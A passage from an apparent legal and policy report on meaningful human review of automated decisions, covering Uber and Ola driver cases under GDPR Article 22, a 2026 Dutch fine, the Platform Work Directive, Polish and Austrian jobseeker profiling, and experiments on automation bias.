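The court also considered decisions that no person had reviewed, where the dispute was about how much they affected the driver. According to Mike, it regarded temporary fraud blocks as reversible and ride allocation as having only short-term economic effects. The drivers also had not shown that Ola's earnings profiles or its detection of irregularities significantly affected them. Ola's penalties were different because they changed what drivers were owed under their contracts. The court ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria for a penalty and the role of each, so that drivers could check whether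 the penalty was correct and lawful. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time a European court had recognised a right to such an explanation under the GDPR.

### What changed on appeal

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion about Uber's risk team. It found that Uber had breached Article 22 by closing the accounts of three of the four drivers by solely automated means.

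Uber described much the same procedure as before. Two employees on a team in Kraków had the final say, and under internal protocols they had to consider other facts besides the software's signal. The appeal court wanted to know how they had influenced the result, but Uber did not explain this. Uber had not shown that its manual investigations were much more than "a purely symbolic act", as WageIndicator's *April 2023* puts it. The court also had no examples or figures for drivers whose cases the team had decided on the basis of a conversation after a temporary block.

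The fourth driver lost. Uber said that somebody had interviewed him in person before closing his account, and he did not dispute it. The court considered this enough to make real human involvement plausible. (Mike writes that all four drivers had no genuine opportunity to be heard, but BDK Advokati's account of the reasoning clearly excepts this one.)

The interview therefore distinguished the driver who lost from those who won. The reviewers' location probably mattered little in itself, since an employee in either Kraków or London can telephone a London driver or approve a fraud signal without calling anyone. The number of reviewers did not help Uber either, because the court had no evidence of their work in the individual case, such as a question to the driver, a fact they had checked or a signal they had rejected.

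The accounts of the case support only the conclusion that Uber failed to prove, for three drivers, that its remote reviewers understood the software's output, could hear the driver or were free to disagree with the software. Mike goes further and reads the judgment as showing that the reviewers plainly failed a demanding test requiring all three. They may have worked carefully but left no useful record, although a company that closes accounts for fraud ought to keep one.

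The interview was not especially good proof either, because an employee can ask a driver about ten trips and then follow the software anyway. A conversation shows only that the employee could have learned something new. A note explaining why the employee was not persuaded by the driver's answers would have been more convincing.

The appeal court limited the right to an explanation of the logic to solely automated decisions, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. Uber therefore owed the other three drivers an explanation but not the interviewed driver, because a human had taken part in his case. He did know what Uber accused him of, since the message he received had described the behaviour. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes, and prefers the broader view of the Austrian data protection authority, which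 granted an explanation in such a case in 2020.

In its three rulings that day, the appeal court also took a wider view of what counts as a significant automated decision. The processes it placed under Article 22 included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and computing fraud probability scores, according to Biber (2024) in *Between Humans and Machines*. The companies had to disclose the factors and their weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for the decisions. Uber and Ola invoked trade secrecy, but the court found that protecting their secrets did not require them to withhold everything. In October 2023, a court imposed a penalty of 584,000 euros on Uber for failing to comply with the disclosure order, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

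### What two reviewers could have found out

On paper, the members of the risk team had a good deal of authority, because an account stayed open unless both agreed to close it.

The value of a second reviewer depends on whether she forms her own opinion. Suppose each reviewer recognises 60% of false fraud signals. If they work independently, both miss only 16% of them (0.4 times 0.4). If the second reviewer sees the first one's conclusion and always follows it, Uber wrongly closes the account in 40% of these cases, just as it would with one reviewer. Automation bias may also lead both to favour the software's signal. A court can't tell from the unanimity rule alone how independent the reviewers' judgments were, either from each other or from the software.

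Capability should have been less of a problem than at the invented bank with its 400-variable model, because ERAF worked with rules. An employee can understand a rule if the software shows which one the driver broke. If the software flags a trip because the driver drove 14 kilometres when the shortest route was 9, she can open the map, check the distance and see whether the driver took the same kind of detour on other trips. She would learn much less from a fraud probability alone.

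But the map doesn't show why the driver took the longer route. The passenger may have asked to stop at a cash machine, or the police may have closed a bridge. The reviewer can sometimes find this out from traffic reports or from the passenger, but often the quickest way is to ask the driver. If she doesn't, she can review every entry in the file and still miss the reason, because the file contains only what Uber recorded.

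This obstacle is different from the number of variables. A reviewer can manage dozens of readable rules, and hearing a driver's explanation takes a few minutes. Uber probably could have given the three drivers a real review with the tools it already had. If a program combined hundreds of signals into one score, the reviewer would need some way of understanding the score as well as a conversation with the driver.

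A driver who cheats can invent a closed bridge when asked to explain a trip, and an employee who tells him exactly which rule he broke may help him avoid detection next time. Uber made a similar argument when it refused to explain its anti-fraud processes. This is a good reason not to publish every threshold, but an employee can still ask about a particular trip and check the answer. For example, she can ask why the journey was 14 kilometres long without revealing that the limit is 12.

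### The fine of 2026

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, the second-largest GDPR fine so far, for blocking accounts that no human had looked at first. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. A human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took the complaints to the French authority, CNIL. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

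It found that Uber had breached the prohibition in Article 22 by automatically deactivating drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings. It also found a breach of Article 13, which requires a controller to inform people when it collects their data, because Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), deactivations for suspected fraud were temporary, those for low ratings could be temporary or permanent, and both involved a "complete absence of human intervention".

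The criteria of authority, capability and thorough assessment don't help much in analysing these decisions, because there was no reviewer to apply them to. The legal question is whether an exception applied and whether Uber offered a proper review afterwards. An automatic fraud block may be one of the better candidates for the contract exception. If a driver appears to be charging passengers for imaginary trips at night, the company has a reason to stop him before an employee is available to look at the case. But it would have to show that no less intrusive measure, such as delaying the payment, would work, and it would have to let the driver explain himself to somebody who can lift the block.

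Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, took a stricter line in public. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) quotes her statement that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. She is right where no exception applies. In those cases, either the employee has to review cases as fast as the fraud happens, or the block has to wait for her review.

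Uber called the fine disproportionate and said that its policies include human reviews and allow drivers to dispute suspensions. A spokesperson told Nairametrics, a Nigerian business publication, that Uber stopped the automatic fraud blocks in 2021 and the deactivations based on ratings in 2022. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

The two sides disagree about the permanent deactivations. Sterling reports that Uber told Reuters it had never automated them. However, Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* that the company said it "no longer" closed accounts permanently by automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. The difference may come from a journalist's paraphrase, but if Uber did review individual cases, records of those reviews should easily settle the question.

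Uber also argued that few drivers had suffered. In 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe because of low ratings. That number covers only one year and leaves out the fraud blocks, so it is a poor guide to the total. Such a small number also weakens any claim that human review was impractical. At two hours per driver, 126 reviews would have taken 252 hours, or less than seven weeks of one employee's time. An employee could have noticed, for example, that most of a driver's bad ratings came from a week when his air conditioning was broken.

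The argument that fraud blocks were usually brief is more serious, because the district court had accepted something similar in 2021. The authority considered the blocks significant because a blocked driver can't earn anything through Uber. Both views have some force. A driver blocked for 20 minutes may lose one trip, while a driver who earns 150 euros a day and waits ten days for an answer loses 1,500 euros. Drivers don't know at the outset how long a block will last, so a company that relies on blocks being brief should at least guarantee a time limit.

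Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision when the European Data Protection Board summarised the case on 8 October 2026. Rijo calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, while the legal maximum is 4%. The courts could uphold the fine without deciding whether Uber's current reviews are good enough. Judging those reviews would require asking the same questions that the appeal court asked about Kraków.

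### When small decisions add up

The authority could identify the moment when a driver lost access to the app. Many platform decisions have no such moment. For example, software offers a trip to one driver and not to another, adjusts a price by 40 cents or moves a courier down a list. Mike argues that regulators should judge such steps together if their combined effect on a person is significant.

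If the software passes over a driver for one additional trip a day, and each trip is worth 12 euros to him, he loses 3,000 euros over 250 working days. Most drivers would notice that loss, even though no single trip matters much. If courts applied Article 22 to each trip separately, a company could avoid it by splitting a large decision into many small ones. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU had a related concern about companies splitting one decision between them.

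Two decisions by the Italian data protection authority support Mike's position. In one, the authority examined how the delivery company Deliveroo ranked its riders for access to the busiest shifts. No single shift was decisive, but the ranking affected what riders earned over time, and the authority applied Article 22. In the other, against the delivery company Foodinho, it did not count employees' manual choice of settings as human involvement.

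Mike also sets a limit, since otherwise Article 22 could cover almost every automatic action. If a driver doesn't get a particular trip and this doesn't affect later trips, he excludes the decision. He includes a decision if the software evaluates the driver and changes their standing, for instance by flagging, fining or downgrading them, in a way that affects their access to work and that they can't easily reverse.

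The distinction is useful, but it works poorly for the driver who loses 3,000 euros. Article 22 protects him if he loses the trips because the software lowered his rank after two complaints. It may not protect him if the software makes a fresh calculation each time and happens to disfavour him because he usually waits in the wrong suburb, even though his loss is the same. He can't tell from his phone which of these happened. A regulator would need to see the program to decide whether Article 22 applies, but the driver may need Article 22 to get an explanation of the program.

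The Dutch rulings support Mike's argument less well than he suggests. He says the court in the Ola case recognised the cumulative effect of modest fines. But according to Gellert and colleagues, the penalties were significant because they affected drivers' contractual rights, a reason that would also apply to a single large deduction. Mike also uses the 2021 ruling on unassigned rides to illustrate the limit of his argument, but Biber reports that in 2023 the appeal court included the assignment of rides among the automated decisions. That result fits Mike's argument about adding up small steps better than it fits the limit he sets on it.

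A pending Dutch case may settle more of this. WIE International, a foundation acting for drivers in seven countries, accuses Uber of breaching Article 22 by setting pay and allocating rides automatically. Its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the court summons, cites a preliminary estimate by the economic consultancy Oxera that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of 7,508 euros a year. If the estimate is right, it would be hard to call the combined effect insignificant. But it comes from the claimant's own experts, slightly more than half of the drivers in the dataset did not see their hourly earnings fall, and Uber may be able to attribute some of the loss to other causes, such as more competition among drivers.

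Applying Article 22 to the whole chain would make the reviewer's job difficult. If the driver in the example receives 20 offers a day, he receives 5,000 a year, and each depended on where other drivers were at that second. Nobody can reconsider them one by one, and the trips are long over. A person also can't approve every match beforehand while passengers wait.

The reviewer could still examine anything that persists between trips, such as a low rank or a fraud flag, and correct it if it is wrong. She could also compare the driver's offers with those of similar drivers in the same area and ask the engineers to explain a large gap. This is closer to an audit than to rereading a file. It may lead to compensation or a change in the software, but would not change the original decisions. Mike recommends both periodic human review of outcomes and thresholds that trigger human intervention, which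 seems more workable than involving a human at every step.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has since adopted separate rules for companies like Uber in Directive (EU) 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive. The directive addresses both cases where no human reviews a decision and cases where the reviewer adds little. Its rules on algorithms generally protect self-employed drivers as well as employees.

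Under Article 10, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other equally harmful decision. Unlike Article 22 GDPR, it has no exception for contracts or consent. An automatic block for suspected fraud would therefore be hard to defend, even if it lasted only a few days and the driver could appeal. This solves the problem of drivers losing their income "from one moment to the next", as Verdier put it, but a platform may have to let a suspected fraudster keep working until an employee has looked at the case.

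Platforms must also provide enough staff to oversee their systems. These staff need the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects them from dismissal or other punishment for using that authority, so a risk team member could rely on it if her manager thought she cleared too many drivers.

At least every two years, the platform must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how individual decisions made or supported by its systems affect workers. This evaluation could reveal the loss of 3,000 euros, which would not be visible in the data for any single trip. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of workers' rights, the platform must take steps, which may include changing the system or switching it off.

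Article 11 gives the worker a right to an explanation of a decision that an automated system took or supported. Because it covers supported decisions, it would help somebody like the fourth Uber driver, whose interview took his case outside Article 22 GDPR. The platform must name a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts and reasons. For a suspension or termination, it must also give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

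The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise and substantiated reply within two weeks, which is a long time for a driver without savings. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, offer adequate compensation. The directive doesn't expressly require anyone to speak to the driver before the account closes, so the employee who decides may again know only what the software recorded.

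Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. In August, IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) described that work as under way. Where a country is late, drivers generally have to rely on Article 22 GDPR. The directive will not help the London drivers who won in Amsterdam, because it covers platform work performed in the EU.

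## Employment offices in Poland and Austria: case workers who could overrule a profile

Case workers in Polish and Austrian employment offices met the people whose profiles they reviewed, and the rules let them overrule the computer's result. Uber's reviewers in Kraków, by contrast, worked at a distance from the drivers, and the company couldn't show that they had influenced the result. The Polish and Austrian systems also used very little data, 24 questions in Poland and ten characteristics in Austria, so the number of variables would not explain a failure of human review there.

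### Poland: 24 questions and three profiles

The Polish labour ministry introduced its scoring system in May 2014, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. A case worker interviewed each unemployed person at a computer and entered the answers. The interview had 24 questions, according to the Eticas Foundation, which studies the social effects of algorithms. The questions measured the person's "distance from the labour market" and their readiness to enter or return to it. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, according to the digital rights report series GISWatch, and the final calculation put the person into one of three profiles.

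The profile determined which help somebody could get, such as job placement, vocational training, an apprenticeship or an activation allowance. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be put in the third profile, which in practice reduced their chances of assistance (AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*). A wrong profile could deprive someone of a training course and perhaps the job it would have led to. Article 22 GDPR applied only during the last part of the scheme, from May 2018, but the same questions arise about the case workers' reviews as about any other human review.

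*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a study of the scheme, describes front-line staff as "theoretically allowed" to change the automatic result. They reportedly did so in about 0.6% of cases, though this figure is unconfirmed. The usual explanations for the low rate are that staff had too little time, feared having to justify a change and trusted the system. All three are plausible but also unconfirmed.

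Case workers' ability to assess a profile was a bigger problem. The ministry called the algorithm "not public information" and refused to disclose it until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016. According to an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, even the questions became public only after the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, intervened. Unless the ministry told its staff more than it told the public, a case worker in the first two years knew a person's answers and profile but not how the answers determined the profile.

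Suppose a man who lives in a village and has no car is assigned to the third profile. If the case worker knows the points for each answer, she may find that his answer about transport kept him out of the second profile. She also knows that a bus to the nearest town starts next month, so she has a good reason to change the result. Without the points, she sees only 24 plausible answers and a profile. She could check all the answers in 48 minutes, at the two minutes per entry assumed for the invented bank, and still not know which one kept him out of the second profile.

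However, she has an advantage over the bank's reviewer, because the man is sitting in front of her. She can put the profile aside, ask what he has done and what he wants to do, and decide for herself which programme would suit him. But if she disagrees with five profiles a day and spends ten minutes justifying each change in writing, she needs an extra 50 minutes, while accepting the computer's result takes no extra time. She will probably save her objections for the worst cases, even if nobody has told her to.

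The scoring table would have helped her only a little, because it was poor. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, a statistical method for measuring personal traits. The designers had also defined the basic variable incorrectly and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analyses. A case worker could have added up the points correctly and still sent the man to the wrong programme.

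In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. These opinions about the system in general don't show how many individual profiles were wrong, but they make it harder to believe that staff left profiles unchanged because the profiles were nearly always right.

### What a low override rate can mean

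If the reported figure is correct, case workers changed six out of every 1,000 profiles. Assuming for simplicity that they never changed a correct profile, at least three situations would produce this number.

| Situation | Wrong profiles | Wrong profiles the case workers recognise | Profiles they change | Wrong profiles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Deferential case workers | 200 | 100 | 6 | 194 |
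| Case workers who lack information | 200 | 6 | 6 | 194 |

The override rate is 0.6% in all three situations. In the first, the review works well and there is little to correct. In the second, the case workers know of 100 mistakes and leave 94 uncorrected, perhaps because a manager would question the changes. In the third, they notice very few mistakes and correct all of those. Better protection for staff who disagree with a profile would help in the second situation but do almost nothing in the third, where the case workers need to know how the computer arrived at the profile.

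An employment office could find out which situation it is in by choosing 200 people at random and having two experienced case workers assess each person separately, without seeing the profile. If the system is accurate, the profile should be wrong for about two of the 200, while in the other situations it should be wrong for about 40. Experienced case workers make mistakes too, so the office should give most weight to cases where the two agree with each other and disagree with the profile.

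This test can't distinguish deference from a lack of information. To tell them apart, the office could ask case workers to write down their own choice of profile before they see the computer's. If their choice differs for 100 out of 1,000 people but they override the computer for only six, they are deferring to it. If their choice differs for only about six, they lack the information to disagree. The office could also drop the written justification in some branches and show staff the points for each answer in others. More overrides in the first group would point to deference, and more in the second to missing information.

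Differences between case workers are also informative if the office assigns people to them at random. When one case worker changes 8% of profiles and another changes none, the quality of the profiles can't explain the difference. At least one of them is probably getting many cases wrong, though the rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

Complaints are less useful for estimating how many wrong profiles case workers missed. AlgorithmWatch reports that many unemployed people in Poland challenged their profiles under administrative law. If, hypothetically, 40% of these complaints succeeded, this would show that case workers had missed mistakes. But people with strong cases are more likely to complain, so the share of wrong profiles among everyone else could be much lower. It could also be high among people who didn't know they could complain.

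The recorded rate may also miss some of the case workers' influence, because they entered the answers themselves. A man who says he might move for work if the pay were good enough hasn't clearly said yes or no. A case worker who expects "no" to put him in the third profile can enter "yes", and the statistics will show an automatic result that nobody changed. HIIG makes the general point that how automated a system is depends above all on how people use it, which may differ from what its designers intended. An office could look for this by checking its records for how often staff changed an answer just before saving a profile.

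Such quiet corrections may help the man, but they are a poor substitute for an override. The case worker records no reasons, so nobody can check whether she also does this for people she doesn't like. She has to guess the secret scoring rules correctly for the correction to work. And a person who later contests the profile will find an answer in the file that they didn't quite give.

The available evidence makes an accurate system the least likely explanation for Poland's low override rate, because Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found such basic faults in the system. It is harder to tell whether case workers deferred to the profile or lacked the information to question it, and the rate alone would not show which. The secrecy of the scoring rules suggests that missing information was part of the problem, while the reported fear of having to justify a change suggests deference. Both may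 have been at work in the same office.

The scheme ended for a different reason. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred it to the Constitutional Court, mainly on the ground that parliament, not the government, should have set out in law which data the tool could use. The objection was sound, but parliament could have met it by listing the same 24 questions in a statute, without giving case workers more time or information. The government later decided to scrap the system, and job centres stopped using it in 2019. The Austrian courts had to address the role of the staff directly.

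### Austria: ten characteristics and an adviser

The Austrian public employment service, the AMS, began in 2016 to develop a model called AMAS, short for the German for "labour market opportunities assistance system". The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, lists its ten inputs:

- age group
- gender
- group of countries the person comes from
- education
- health impairments
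- care responsibilities
- occupational group
- previous career
- regional labour market
- length of time with the AMS

The model used them to estimate the probability that a person would be employed for a certain number of days within a certain future period. It then placed the person in a group with high, medium or low chances. According to AMS's *AMAS ganz kurz KundInnenkommunikation*, a guide to talking to clients about the system, everyone under 18 was automatically placed in the medium group, as was anyone under 25 who would otherwise have been in the low group.

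The AMS wanted to spend most of its support on the medium group, where it expected help to make the most difference. People with high chances were to find work quickly through job placement. The trade publication PPC Land reports in its account of the final judgment, *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, that those with low chances kept access to 90 to 95% of the support measures but not to expensive specialised training. The loss may have been small for most of them, but it mattered to anyone who needed that training to return to work.

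Under a national guideline, advisers were to discuss the jobseeker's wishes, career and reasons for being unemployed, and to treat the estimate as a starting point for assessing the jobseeker's prospects together. If the jobseeker disagreed with the adviser's assessment, the adviser had to record this in the written agreement on support. The AMS also trained its advisers to question the computer's result before adopting it, and in particular to consider things the model left out, such as motivation, debts, addiction and housing.

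Such a conversation can matter because the model's categories were rough. The model divided education into three levels: compulsory schooling, an apprenticeship and a high school diploma. Suppose a woman trained as a nurse abroad, but her file shows only compulsory schooling because Austria has not recognised her diploma. The model might put her in the low group. An adviser can learn about the diploma in five minutes and move her to the medium group, which gives her access to the training she needs to work as a nurse again. Like the officials who check airline matches, the adviser has evidence that the software did not use.

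Advisers could also get an explanation of how the model had classified a person. If they doubted the result, an "AMAS representative" in each regional office could check whether it was plausible. A later calculation could not overwrite an adviser's correction. Mike treats a review as rubber-stamping if staff lack either criteria for interpreting the result or the authority to depart from it. On paper, the Austrian advisers had both, while the Polish case workers seem to have had only the authority.

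The AMS also tracked how often advisers changed the result, so that it could step in if someone routinely accepted it. This was sensible, but the number would have been as ambiguous as in Poland. An adviser who accepts 99% of results may be careless or may have clients whom the model describes well. Advisers who know that their changes are being counted may also change a few borderline cases every month to look independent. The AMS would have had to read some of the files to find out whether the changes were justified.

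One passage in the guide for talking to clients fits awkwardly with this. If a client asks why the adviser rates their chances a certain way, the guide suggests answering that the rating is the result of a probability calculation, not the adviser's personal assessment. That accurately describes where the number comes from, and the adviser could go on to give her own view. But the client has asked for the adviser's view. The suggested answer lets her avoid forming one, and a busy adviser may well say nothing more.

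### From the ban to the ruling of 2025

Advisers were to use AMAS in every case from 1 January 2021. In August 2020, the Austrian data protection authority prohibited it from that date unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority argued, much like the Polish commissioner, that the law had to mention this kind of profiling expressly. It also considered the system a breach of Article 22. It accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the last word, but considered those guidelines non-binding and impossible for outsiders to enforce, so an adviser might rely on the profile alone in individual cases.

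The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. It found that the guidelines were binding within the AMS and clearly left the decision to the advisers, so the decisions were not solely automated. The authority had warned that shorter appointments would lead advisers to copy the result routinely. The court replied that whether the AMS prevented its staff from misusing the system was a separate question from whether the system was lawful, and that the case did not cover it.

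This reasoning would make Article 22 easy to avoid. A controller could write a manual requiring employees to think for themselves, give them three minutes per case, and treat the resulting rubber-stamping as a breach of the manual. The Article 29 Working Party's test is whether employees actually influence the result, which can't be determined from the manual.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set the judgment aside on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the CJEU's decision on SCHUFA, for which it had waited. The advisers' right to the last word did not settle the matter, it held, because the bank in the SCHUFA case had also had the last word on the loan. What mattered was whether the model's estimate was decisive for the group in which a person ended up. (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), in *Automated Administrative Decisions*, follow this line from SCHUFA's scores to the AMS.)

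The court accepted that instructions and training might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on AMAS, but the estimate could still be decisive. This test is stricter, at least in its wording, than the working party's. If an adviser listens carefully to every client but gives the computer's estimate so much weight that the conversation almost never changes the client's group, Article 22 may still apply under the Austrian court's approach, even though she is involved and probably sincere.

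The court found that existing law allowed the AMS to process the data, including the health data, to assess people's chances. But the act governing the AMS contained no rule authorising automated decisions in the sense of Article 22. If the estimate was decisive, AMAS was therefore prohibited unless the AMS could find a sufficient legal basis elsewhere. The lower court had made no findings on which other factors advisers considered and how much weight they gave them, so the court sent the case back.

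On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again decided in favour of the AMS, this time after examining the advisers' role in detail. According to PPC Land, the court found that a personal interview always came before the assessment, that advisers were authorised "or even obliged" to depart from the calculated value, and that their involvement was substantive. It relied on the advisers' training, the explanations available to them, the plausibility checks and the tracking of changes. Each office also had an ombudsman for complaints. The court saw no indication that advisers would treat the estimate as decisive despite these safeguards, and it was not persuaded by expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations.

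This broad view of the organisation fits a trend that *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) found in a survey of more than 70 cases. Courts and authorities increasingly consider reporting lines and staff training when they decide whether a human was meaningfully involved. The AMS had prepared its advisers far better than most of the controllers described so far, and the ruling provides a useful list of what good preparation involves.

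But preparation is only indirect evidence of influence, and Uber's internal protocols had not satisfied the Amsterdam appeal court. The Austrian court seems to have asked whether anything suggested that the advisers would defer to the computer, which lightens the burden of proof that the GDPR places on the controller.

Even the override rate would not have been enough for the court to determine whether the estimate was decisive. Suppose advisers see the estimate for 1,000 people and agree with it in 950 cases, an override rate of 5%. For another 1,000 similar people, the advisers decide first and see the estimate afterwards. If they agree with it in 930 cases, seeing the estimate changed only about 20 decisions per 1,000, and the advisers mostly reached the same conclusions on their own. If they agree in only 600, seeing the estimate changed about 350 decisions and largely determined the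 result, even though the override rate is the same.

The AMS could have run such a comparison, since a pilot had started at the end of 2018. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a news agency report, quotes AMS head Johannes Kopf as saying that the ban forced the service to delete everything connected with AMAS in the autumn of 2020, including almost all of an innovation worth around 2.5 million euros. Any records of how advisers had dealt with the estimates were presumably deleted too, so it was too late for a comparison by the time of the ruling. The court therefore had to judge a system that had never gone into mandatory use, largely by the rules its designers had written for it.

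The ruling did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). Eurofound also writes that the decision supports the continued use of AMAS, but the system no longer exists, and Kopf has ruled out reviving it. He said that one would probably use AI today instead of the regression calculations used then. A regression adds up weighted inputs, so an adviser with the weights and ten facts about a client could check the estimate by hand. If a successor used a more opaque model, the adviser could still ask the nurse about her diploma, but would find it much harder to see why the model had put her in the low group.

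## Experiments with people who check algorithmic advice

The Austrian court that approved the jobseeker profiles was not persuaded by expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. Recent experiments give the court's view some support, since people often ignore advice from a machine. But many of them ignore good advice as well as bad, so this tendency does little to help someone whose application the machine has wrongly rejected.

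### Biased advice in hiring and lending

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni et al., 2025), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first recruited 528 people to act as applicants, so that they would know each applicant's real performance. Each applicant added up rows of four numbers for five minutes, which stood in for a job. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and could repay any amount from 0 to 300. The researchers then trained models on the results. The "generic" models predicted performance from age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans.

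Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair model's grades, and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the grades might lead them to discriminate. Everyone's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed recommendations from the fair and the generic models equally often. The advice did not improve their choices.

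| Average result | No model | Fair model | Generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment, applicants chosen | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Loan repayment, applicants recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Correct sums, applicants chosen | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums, applicants recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Professionals who decided alone did about as well as random selection of applicants, and those with a model did no better. The models' lead may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 people. But the professionals couldn't have known that, and they later complained that they had received no feedback on their choices. The researchers concluded that the main problem was algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias.

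Even so, professionals who saw the generic model's grades chose Italians less often than those who decided alone. Reviewers can look very independent and still pass on some of a model's bias. For example, an employer might have 1,000 pairs of equally good applicants, each with one German and one Italian, and a model that always strongly recommends the German. If the staff follow it 55% of the time, they override it in 45% of cases but still hire 550 Germans and 450 Italians.

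The effect on gender is less clear. Without a model, a woman paired with a comparable man had about a 54% chance of being chosen. In the report's main analysis, the generic model reduced this preference for women. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues go further in a conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, writing that the preference turned into discrimination against women. In both accounts, the fair model brought choices closer to equality, but the professionals' own preferences still influenced those choices.

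A controller would not have learned much of this by asking its staff. Professionals who said they had relied on the model were no more likely to follow it than the others. Despite the warning, those with the generic model rated it as fair as the other group rated the fair model. In later interviews with 13 participants, many saw it as their role to represent their employer's view, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

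### Mistakes that people notice

The professionals had to predict how a stranger would behave, which is difficult with or without a machine. Checking a number against a document is much easier. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the answers themselves to control the mistakes. Participants saw a table from a report and a statement about one of its figures, and had to decide whether the statement was correct.

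Participants caught 82% of the errors in which two digits were mixed up or the number was otherwise written incorrectly. They caught about 77% of the errors in which the AI had taken a number from the wrong row or column. But when the number was in the right place and the task's rules excluded it, they caught only 31%, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

The same difference exists in the invented benefits office. Most reviewers with a payslip would find the mistyped income, but fewer might remember that a refund of travel expenses may not count as income. A review can therefore miss many errors even when the file is short and a document supports every figure.

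The researchers offered half of the participants a bonus of 75 pence for being among the most accurate tenth, but this made no clear difference. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been trying their best.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptical participants caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct answers. Their scepticism helped because four of the seven answers that counted towards the results were wrong. In an office where 95% of the machine's decisions are correct, the same scepticism could do more harm than good, so this result alone doesn't justify an employer choosing sceptics as reviewers.

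### Too much trust and too little

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on two kinds of mistake caused by automation bias. People follow wrong advice (an error of commission), or they miss a problem that the machine did not flag (an error of omission). A bank's reviewer who upholds a refusal because the score is 18% may be making the first mistake. She makes the second if she checks only the 20 variables that the software lists as important and misses that the record of the applicant's nine years with the same employer was lost.

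The first kind has to be measured carefully, because a doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as a computer may have copied it or may have made the same mistake independently. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a better measure, which counts the cases where someone was right at first and then switched to the machine's wrong answer. It also cites a 2017 meta-analysis, covering tasks such as reading electrocardiograms, in which faulty advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. If 20 out of 100 doctors would have been wrong without the computer, about 25 would be wrong with its bad advice. That is a serious effect, but most of the doctors in this example would still be right.

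This measure requires a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the machine's answer, and knowledge of the right answer. An ordinary office usually has neither, and nobody learns the right answer for a refused loan. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, consider this a serious obstacle to proving automation bias in law. They also stress that the bias has several causes, including the system's design, the reviewer's motivation and the organisation around them. A controller can therefore do more to reduce it than tell reviewers to be careful.

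In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the United States Military Academy and members of the general public made an identification and then saw an AI's advice. Some switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In both groups, however, people discounted correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The study did not test whether they would also miss problems the AI did not mention.

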